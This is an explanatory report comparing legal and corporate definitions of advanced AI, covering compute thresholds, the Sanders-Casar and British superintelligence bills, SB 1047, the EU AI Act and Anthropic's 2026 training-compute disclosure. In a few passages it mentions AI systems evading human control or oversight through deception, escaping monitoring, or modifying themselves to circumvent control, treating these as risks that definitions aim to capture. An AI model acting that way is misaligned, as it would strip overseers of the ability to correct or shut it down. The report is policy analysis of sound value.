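# How laws, treaties and AI companies define advanced AI: by compute, ability, economic impact or threat to the state

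## What a legal definition of advanced AI has to do

A law, treaty, executive order or company charter on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to state which systems it covers. In September 2026 lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom each put forward a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence". The two bills, neither of which is law, define the term differently. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The British bill covers a system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services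 or the police. That wording comes from the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill.

The American wording covers a system that does nearly all research and office work better than people do but can't resist the police, while the British wording does not. A specialized hacking program that could paralyze British police and military networks, but do little else, is probably covered by the British wording and not the American. Changing a single verb can also change which systems are covered. Earlier that month the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance. When the bill came out, press accounts mentioned only systems that exceed it. An AI that equals people without surpassing them would be illegal under the summary but, on that half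 of the definition, legal under the bill as the press described it.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the program does well on a large body of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the figure 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) recurs in American proposals. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at such a figure. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another or with people. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most advanced general-purpose models of its time, though the exact definition varies among the laws that use the phrase.

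Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence means AI that goes well beyond that. Neither term has an agreed exact meaning, and the everyday sense of "superintelligence" has been shifting. The week the American bill came out, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). By the end of the month, the US standards agency NIST had a web page headed *Super intelligence* that described its ordinary work on AI research, testing and standards.

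This drift matters in court because judges in many jurisdictions give legal terms their "ordinary meaning". The Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, points out in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that this may differ from the experts' meaning. If a statute banned superintelligence without defining it, a judge would have to decide whether the word meant a machine that outthinks humanity or whatever systems a standards agency was testing.

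The institute's review covers 101 definitions of advanced AI across 69 terms. Some describe a system's form, some the research path that leads to it, and others its effects on society or particular dangerous abilities. The review also separates definitions by purpose, since a scientist who wants to build AI needs different wording from a regulator who wants to restrain it. It concludes that definitions by social impact or ability usually work better for regulation than technical ones.

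Lawmakers have struggled even with the simpler task of defining AI in general. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article by the legal scholar Paul Weitzel in the Wayne Law Review, collects 100 definitions from laws, national strategies and international agreements in 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions broad enough to include a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and another third had no definition. A sundial meets any definition that only requires turning something in the surroundings into an output that people act on. Weitzel's sample concerns AI in general, so it does not measure how well laws pick out the most advanced systems.

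Bad wording also spreads from one law to another. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trace almost every legal definition of AI to one of four families in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft legislation. They found that drafters often copy a whole definition into a law with quite different goals but leave out the accompanying terms that limited its scope.

### Duties, triggers and bans

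Legal definitions of advanced AI do three jobs: they mark who owes duties, trigger an action, or mark what the law forbids.

Executive Order 14110, for example, used a definition to assign duties. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, and President Trump has since revoked it. It required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", and the definition of that phrase determined which companies had to report.

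A triggering definition applies at a particular moment, perhaps in an emergency. A "kill switch" is a power to shut AI systems down, and whoever holds it needs wording they can apply in hours. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". An official applying this definition during a cyberattack would have to predict the attack's effect on international stability. Because of the "and", the definition would also exclude, on a strict reading, a system that compromised national security and escaped oversight but did not upend international stability. The wording in ControlAI's bill is different and does not mention international stability.

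The Sanders-Casar bill and its British counterpart use their definitions to set bans, and a ban needs a more precise definition than a reporting duty does. A company that is unsure whether a reporting duty covers its new model can file the report anyway, which takes only some paperwork. The Institute for Law and AI argues in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that uncertainty still does harm, because some firms do more than the law requires, others break it by accident, and the public suffers from weaker compliance and more litigation. But under a ban, a company that is unsure can avoid the risk of breaking the law only by stopping the work. The penalties are also much harsher, with up to 20 years in prison under the American bill and up to life under ControlAI's draft.

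Both bills would also punish recklessness, so a developer could commit a crime without meaning to build anything illegal. The American bill forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors had already announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw products now in use. A prosecutor could base a case on the same statement.

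Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that, with a danger of that size, a vague boundary may be useful because it keeps developers well away from it. But this works only if developers can tell which changes would take them further from the boundary, and that is much harder when the law defines AI by its resemblance to human thought than when it limits a quantity.

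Yet existing texts are mostly more precise where the consequences are lighter. For general-purpose models, the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 depended on whether training had used more than 10^26 operations. The two bans have far heavier consequences but depend on phrases such as "a broad range of domains or tasks" and "render ineffective". This is partly because the bans try to describe the danger itself, which is much harder to measure than the computing used in training.

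### From computing power to harm

Training a model with more compute usually makes it more capable. A more capable model poses a greater risk because it can do more harm, whether a person misuses it or it acts in ways nobody intended. Legislators want to prevent that harm, but they have to write the law around a proxy that they can observe before the harm occurs.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a compute threshold as a proxy for ability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxy can easily stop serving their purpose. Compute becomes a worse proxy for ability as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The risk from a dangerous ability also depends on the model's safeguards. Executive Order 14110 deliberately ignored these, so a model that met its description counted even if the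 developer had added protections against misuse. Companies can also respond to a threshold by staying just below it, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The five kinds of definition in current laws and proposals attach to this chain at different places.

| Kind of definition | What it turns on | Place in the chain | When someone can check it |
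|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations in training | The start | Before training, by estimate |
| General ability | Performance compared with humans or on benchmarks | Ability | Once there is a model to test |
| Named dangerous abilities | Skill at, for example, weapons design, hacking or evading oversight | Between ability and risk | After specialized tests |
| Threat to the state | Power to overcome a government or its forces | Risk, close to harm | Perhaps only when it happens |
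| Economic impact | Work done, money earned or change in the economy | A side branch from ability | After people put the system to use |

Definitions based on training compute are easier to measure than those based on harm, but they are less closely tied to the dangers that matter. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards, but the figure doesn't directly show whether the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon. The British definition is based on threat to the state. Few people would dispute that the law should cover a system that can put the army and the police out of action, but nobody can safely run a full test of that ability.

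Economic definitions fit this pattern badly. Accountants can count revenue about as reliably as engineers count computing operations, but only after the system is in wide use. Revenue also measures commercial success rather than danger. The most dangerous model in existence could earn nothing if the company that built it kept it for its own research.

Drafters often combine ability and compute in a definition to get the advantages of both. Executive Order 14110 defined models by their dangerous abilities, but also set a compute threshold to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The European Union's AI Act bases its definition on "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In practice, both texts use the threshold to sort models and the description of abilities to explain the threshold's purpose.

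### Enforceable, stable and complete

Three tests help in comparing these definitions. The first is whether a definition is enforceable, meaning that someone can tell whether the law covers a given system before it does harm. The developer has to judge this first, when deciding what to build, and a regulator or court does so only later. Judging it in advance is hard, but a definition that people can apply only after a catastrophe allows for punishment and does little for prevention. Small phrases can add to the difficulty. For example, the sponsors' summary of the American bill includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities. To comply, a developer would have to test the model as it stands and also work out what other people could make of it with a little more training.

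A definition is stable if it will cover the same kind of system in three years. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the standard cautionary example, American export controls of the 1990s. Officials restricted the sale of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that the government had to change the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries. The review calls this "governance misspecification," meaning that what a law specifies gradually stops matching the law's goal.

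A definition's wording can go out of date, just as its numbers can. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, revised its widely copied definition of an AI system to make sure it covered programs of that type. Cavello and colleagues contrast this with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, an American bill of 2019 that covers "automated decision systems" whatever technology they use. Its definition needed no update because the drafters had tied it to the decisions a system makes about people, which change more slowly than software. It is much less clear whether advanced AI offers an equally stable basis for a definition, since much of the worry concerns abilities that no system has shown yet.

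A legal definition is complete if it covers the risks its drafters had in mind. For advanced AI, these include misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. Executive Order 14110 named both kinds in its list of dangerous abilities, which ranged from chemical and biological weapons to "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out systems that worried its drafters, and over-inclusive if it covers systems that did not. Over-inclusion has to count as a fault too, because otherwise drafters could make a definition complete by covering everything.

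How much it matters that a definition is too broad or too narrow depends on what the law does. Weitzel doubts that any single definition of AI can work in every field, and suggests that legislators decide for each law which way they would rather err. A reporting duty can be too broad, because the only harm is an unnecessary form. For an emergency shutdown power, missing a dangerous system may be the worse mistake. Both mistakes are serious in a criminal ban, since a definition that is too narrow may allow what the law is meant to stop, and one that is too broad may send people to prison for work that threatened nobody.

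## Definitions by training compute

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. For most of these models, engineers estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens the model trains on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies the parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards to find how much the parameter contributed to the model's error, which takes about four more. The essay *scaling laws as governance clocks* lists GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as having 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula therefore gives a training compute of about 3.2×10^23 operations.

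Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers count only these "active" ones. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters on 4×10^13 (40 trillion) tokens. Multiplying the two numbers, and then multiplying by six, gives 4.8×10^25 operations. That is well above the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, but a little under half of the 10^26 in American texts. To exceed the American threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need more than 83 trillion tokens.

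What counts as an operation is ambiguous. The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations" and treat arithmetic on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers alike, although chips do 8-bit arithmetic faster and less precisely. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, writes in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice as fast, but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A cluster of Rubin chips that could do 5×10^25 operations in a month with 16-bit numbers could therefore do 2.2×10^26 with 8-bit numbers, and only the second figure is over the threshold.

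### Executive Order 14110 and the spread of 10^26

One of the two definitions in Executive Order 14110 was based on dangerous abilities. It covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security" or could easily be modified to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that judging this performance is less objective than counting operations.

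The other definition, a threshold of 10^26 operations, was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions. The threshold was lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The department had not finished its conditions when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting duty only ever used these interim thresholds. Under them, a company had to report a harmless chatbot whose training took 1.1×10^26 operations, but not one that took 9×10^25 and could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

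The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, and a DNA model trained with as much compute as GPT-3 would have exceeded it. The lower threshold makes sense if a specialized biology model can be dangerous at a size where a general chatbot is not. It also implies that the same amount of training compute does not correspond to the same danger in every field.

The general threshold of 10^26 operations was based on the state of the technology at the time, not on a finding that models become dangerous at that level. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models then were trained with 5×10^25 operations or fewer. A threshold at twice that amount would cover the next generation, whose abilities nobody could predict.

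Other drafters then used the same number, and it has become the usual American definition of a frontier model. The original drafters chose it because it was just beyond the models of 2023. It appears in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules from January 2025 that the Trump administration later dropped, and in California's SB 53 (summarized in the National Law Review). A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists it as one of several alternative tests of a company's size.

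### The two versions of California's SB 1047

The California bill SB 1047 was drafted to allow for a fixed compute threshold going out of date. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to one trained with that much compute in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks.

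The second part widens the definition over time. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a developer could match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using 2.5×10^25 operations after two years and about 6×10^24 after four. The bill would have covered these models because a model had to meet only one of the two conditions.

This kept the definition tied to ability, but developers had to predict a model's performance before they trained it and compare it with something that may not have existed. According to the institute's figures, nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations when the senate passed the bill. The comparison was also fixed at the level of 2024. As that level became cheap to reach, the bill would have covered small companies and university laboratories, whether or not such models had turned out to be dangerous.

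After critics argued that the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced its performance test with a cost test. The final text covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. In 2024 the cost condition excluded no additional models, because that many operations already cost more than $100 million. But it would exclude more models as computing got cheaper. If $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations and prices halve every two years, then four years later a developer can train a model with 3×10^26 operations for $75 million, and the bill would not cover it. The final text also raised the dollar amount each year with inflation.

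The cost condition would also have weakened another safeguard, a state agency's power to replace 10^26 with a different number from 2027. Only a new law could have changed the $100 million. If algorithms had improved and the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, most of the models it was trying to reach would have cost far less than $100 million and so stayed outside the definition. The agency could have narrowed the definition by raising the compute threshold, but it would have had little power to widen it.

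Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. The May and final versions of SB 1047 reflect different ideas of the danger. The May text makes sense if a given level of ability is dangerous, because it covers models with that ability even as they become cheaper to train. The final text suits someone who worries mainly about the largest companies' experiments and thinks cheap models are for others to deal with.

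### Why legislators choose compute

Despite these problems, a compute threshold lets the developer in the worked example know which legal duties will apply months before buying computing time, which a test of a finished model cannot do. A regulator can also ask for safety measures before the model exists, which matters most if the model could do harm during training or inside the company, before its public release.

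Compute is also easy to count. Two engineers with the same records will get nearly the same number, while experts can disagree for a long time about whether a model performs at a "high level". An inspector who distrusts a company's parameter and token counts can check the total they imply against the hardware. Suppose the company ran 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days at an average of 40% of full speed. The total is about 8.6×10^25 operations. If the company reported 2×10^25, the inspector would have reason to question the figure.

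*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is a good target for governments that want to regulate inputs to AI, because it has properties that no other input has. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide easily, while large computing clusters need buildings, electricity and scarce chips. Parameters and training tokens can also be counted, but either figure alone is misleading, since a developer can train a small model on a lot of text or a large one on little. Compute reflects both, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that many experts consider it the best and most reliable of the three measures.

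A compute threshold also makes it easy for nearly all other developers to tell that a rule does not apply to them. A start-up that trains a model with 10^22 operations knows, without a lawyer or laboratory tests, that it falls below a threshold of 10^26. Under a definition based on dangerous abilities, the same company might have to test its model to show that the law does not cover it.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

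Compute thresholds do much worse on stability, because a given ability takes fewer operations each year while the law's number stays where it was.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 training operations today would need only 10^25 after about 15 months. Most benchmarks last only a few years, or even months, before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The paper therefore combines many benchmarks statistically, placing models and benchmarks on one scale even when two models have never taken the same test.

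Other estimates are slower. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the think tank that publishes Reason magazine, says efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the same tenfold fall takes almost four and a half years. How long a threshold lasts therefore depends heavily on the rate used.

| Time after the law sets its threshold | Compute for the same ability if efficiency grows sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | Compute for the same ability if efficiency doubles every 16 months (Reason Foundation) |
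|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7×10^25 | 5.9×10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8×10^24 | 3.5×10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6×10^23 | 2.1×10^25 |

The last row of the faster column is close to GPT-3's training compute, which suggests some caution about extending a yearly rate so far. Doing so also assumes that the compute needed for every ability falls at the same pace. But even at the slower rate, the required compute falls below 60% of the threshold within a year, which is less time than many legislatures need to amend a law. The officials who updated the American export controls of the 1990s could look up the speed of a new chip, but nobody publishes an official figure for the efficiency of training algorithms.

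Rising spending on training has the opposite effect, pushing more models past any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. It also forecasts that the number added each year will grow, and warns that this could strain regulators and burden more developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, also concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

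Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary large models while missing some very capable smaller ones. Regulators would have to raise it to keep their caseload manageable, but lower it to keep covering the same abilities. They could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of it, which would keep the number of covered models steadier. But then one company's decision to train a giant model would release its competitors' models from regulation, even though those models hadn't changed.

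### Anthropic's figures for 2026

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, quotes Kaplan as adding that many had used "considerably less". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress. Models could therefore fall below the threshold without any company aiming for a number just under it.

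If Executive Order 14110 were still in force with its placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations, Anthropic would not have to report most of its 2026 models to the government. Most of them also fall outside any legal definition of "frontier model" based on 10^26 operations alone. Anthropic itself may still be covered, because SB 53 counts a developer as a "frontier developer" if it has trained even one model above that threshold. The European threshold of 10^25 can still cover models that use considerably less than 10^26 operations.

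The largest models of 2024 were trained with up to 5×10^25 operations. A Claude model from 2026 was trained with about twice that, just under 10^26, yet it is far more capable than a 2024 model would have been with double the compute. By 2026 developers were reaching unfamiliar abilities below the 10^26 threshold, which was meant to mark where such abilities begin.

The threshold may still cover some important models despite the disclosure. Kaplan wrote only of "most" models, and Nesov points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 used about 3×10^26 operations and that the new training methods of 2026 triple efficiency. If so, a developer could now build a model of that level with about 10^26. If these outsider's estimates are roughly right, the threshold still covers the strongest models but may not for much longer.

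The episode also weakens the claim that compute is easy to check. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at 3×10^26 operations and, after the disclosure, considered a figure about four times lower. An error of that size moves a model from one side of the threshold to the other. Inspectors with access to a company's records can count its operations, but competitors, journalists and foreign governments without it have to guess from prices and chip purchases.

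backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because those agreements assume that a dangerous model needs a cluster large enough to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities turn out to need. Another commenter in the thread concludes more narrowly that secret projects are easier than the planners assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

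### Reinforcement learning and pretraining loss

Developers train a modern model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The formula of six operations per parameter per token fits pretraining well but reinforcement learning badly, because in reinforcement learning the model also has to write its attempts, and the developer may throw most of them away. The legal phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power" could include or exclude the discarded attempts. Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on social media that backslashN cites. Another company could read the phrase more narrowly and report a lower number.

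The second stage has a large effect on ability. Kaplan's post responded to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage. Pretraining loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a better algorithm gets more out of the same number of operations.

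But loss doesn't measure what happens in the second stage. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison between models is rough because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from tests with different settings. The three Sonnet models are better evidence because they come from one company.

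Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the field's best scores on Epoch's own index of ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that this shift caused the speedup, but if much of the progress comes from the second stage of training, a limit on the first would push companies to do more of the second. Kaplan warns of this and says it could create new alignment and safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine several measurements, including the finished model's abilities, its skill at escaping monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems AI does.

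A limit on total training operations is harder to evade in this way than a limit on loss, as long as the law explicitly counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But it treats operations in the two stages as equally important, and nobody has shown that they are.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 3×10^26 operations on a large model and then 2×10^25 on a small model distilled from it. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but if a law counts only each model's own training compute, the small model falls far below a threshold of 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways capable models can stay below thresholds.

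A law could require developers to add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. This is workable when one company owns both models. It is harder when a developer buys access to a competitor's model and trains on its answers, since the developer may not know how many operations the competitor used. The rule makes little sense when the answers reach the developer as ordinary web pages. Almost any new model today trains on some text that another model wrote, and legislators would have to decide how much of that text is enough to count the older model's compute toward the new one's total.

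Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. So a small team can change what a model does, or remove its protections against misuse, with too little compute to reach any threshold. The final text of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations, that is 30% of the compute used in the original training, or at least thirty times the typical amount. So the rule would have covered very little fine-tuning other than near-complete retraining.

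### Compute after training

Running a model, which engineers call inference, also uses compute. Developers can often get better answers by having the model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute, because someone could run a model below the threshold with enough compute to match one above it.

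Adding inference to the total does not solve the problem, as the earlier example shows. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so with 200 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4×10^14 operations. If the user lets the model use ten thousand times as many tokens, the answer takes 4×10^18 operations. That could greatly affect its quality, but it is less than a ten-millionth of the compute used in training. Counting one such answer would therefore hardly change the legal total, and if the total included every answer to every user, a model could cross the threshold just by becoming popular. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* makes the general point that such a threshold would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. It suggests keeping 10^26 for pretraining and adding a second, lower threshold.

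The gains from extra inference level off, and getting past that point takes a lot of research. The same paper predicts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could not make good use of most of the compute if given 100,000 times as much. But the paper also shows a case in which performance kept improving over a ten-thousandfold increase. How much a threshold misses therefore depends on the model, and a regulator would have to test the model to find out, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

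### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the best-known defense of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They think a threshold should only identify models that might be risky, which developers would then have to report to the government and examine more closely. Tests and risk assessments would help decide which precautions each model needs. They also say regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures as the technology and the market change.

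Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, published the main criticism the same year, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), and therefore concludes that thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

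Heim and Koessler differ from Hooker mainly over whether a rough first filter is good enough. They do not claim that compute measures risk precisely, and most of Hooker's criticism is of thresholds that stay fixed. Other writers have continued the debate since 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and supports using them to select models for evaluation, reporting and monitoring. It also notes that a group of influential scholars in China has called for them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published a month later, doubts that the approach can survive without major changes.

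Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake for a filter than flagging a harmless one, because tests can soon clear the harmless model, but the dangerous one may never be tested. Better algorithms make such misses more common, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they are now likely with a threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore still supports a compute threshold, but it should be lower than the one most American texts use, and someone should have the power and the duty to revise it. A threshold of 10^25 would mean examining perhaps 165 models by the end of 2028, if the forecast is right. That is a lot of work for a regulator, but not unreasonable for an industry of this size.

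Some draft treaties would ban training above a set number of operations, with no later test to correct the threshold's mistakes. Any model trained below the threshold would be legal, however capable it was. If efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, developers will be able to achieve ten times as much with the same amount of compute every 15 months.

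## Definitions by general ability and benchmark scores

A law can define advanced AI by how well a system performs across many kinds of mental work, instead of using compute as a proxy. Such a definition needs a point of comparison, and drafters and researchers have used people, the best existing models, and fixed scores on a set of tests.

### Comparison with humans

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. The AI can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It can also potentially modify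 or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

Requiring all three characteristics excludes many systems. A model that answered every scientific question better than any scientist, but did nothing until asked, would lack the first. The third excludes far fewer, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" weaken it. A model that can write code for training other models arguably meets it already. The clause on self-modification ends with "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which a lawyer could read as either a further requirement or the drafters' comment.

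Most disputes would therefore be about the comparison with humans. The bill requires only that the AI match people, which is closer to what most researchers call AGI than to superintelligence. It doesn't specify which people. The phrase "domains or tasks" also allows two ways of counting. A system that handles text very well but can't follow a video might qualify if tasks are counted, since so much office work involves text, but not if domains are counted.

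This vagueness does less harm than it would in a ban, because the bill's duties don't depend on the definition. They apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, who would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence comes up only in the program's assignments. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it and, if that seemed likely, propose responses, including nationalization. But a company that built a system with all three characteristics using 9×10^25 operations would not have to join, even though the program is meant to look for such systems.

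The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, that the idea of human-level AI has two basic problems. People's ability at any given kind of mental work varies enormously, so there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and an AI can be far above people on some and well below them on others.

Aguirre suggests reading the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and worries about systems that have a high degree of all three. A chess program is highly intelligent in only one field, and a chatbot can be general without acting on its own. The Senate bill's definition is similar but adds self-modification. Its first characteristic is autonomy, and its second combines generality with intelligence.

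The two differ much more in the level of ability required. Aguirre's table of terms classes general-purpose systems as "human-competitive" if they perform tasks at the level of an average person. The next grades up are "expert-competitive" systems; full AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level; and superintelligence, which outperforms even the combined expertise of humanity. An autonomous system that equaled the average person in most fields and might be able to modify itself would be superintelligence under the bill but "human-competitive", three grades lower, in Aguirre's table.

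Autonomy also depends partly on what people build around a model. Engineers can turn a chatbot into an agent by adding "scaffolding", software that feeds the model's outputs back to it and lets it use tools. A model could therefore gain the bill's first characteristic without any change to the model itself. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" covers this case, but it makes the definition depend on software that nobody has written yet.

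The human level can be hard to establish even on a single test. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. The site has since struck out its claim that this beat every model, including the best, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. With so few participants, one person scoring 20 points lower would have reduced the human average to 81.5%, below Claude Fable's score.

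*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people given questions from nine benchmarks agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. A model that scores 75% on such a test does better than the average participant but gets a quarter of the answers wrong, though some of the official answers may themselves be mistaken. If a statute required AI to "match human performance", a judge would have to decide whether that meant 70% or close to 100%.

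### The European comparison with other models

The European Union's AI Act defines advanced ability by comparing models with each other. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and a model qualifies mainly by having "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

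Read strictly, this definition covers only the most advanced models and excludes any slightly behind them. The Act corrects for that by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 operations also qualify, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the classification rule. Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that developers can challenge the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

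The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company. If a company trains a modest model with 2×10^25 operations at a time when the leading models are far better, the Commission can apply the rules without testing the model. The company, which has the model and the test results, has to argue for removing it from the category. A very efficient model trained with 8×10^24 operations could match the leading models and so meet the definition, but the presumption would not apply, and someone would have to notice the model and test it.

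The Commission can also place a model in the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for deciding this. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, they include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The number of users has little to do with ability, so the Commission can designate a model that is well behind the best ones but has a very large reach in the European market.

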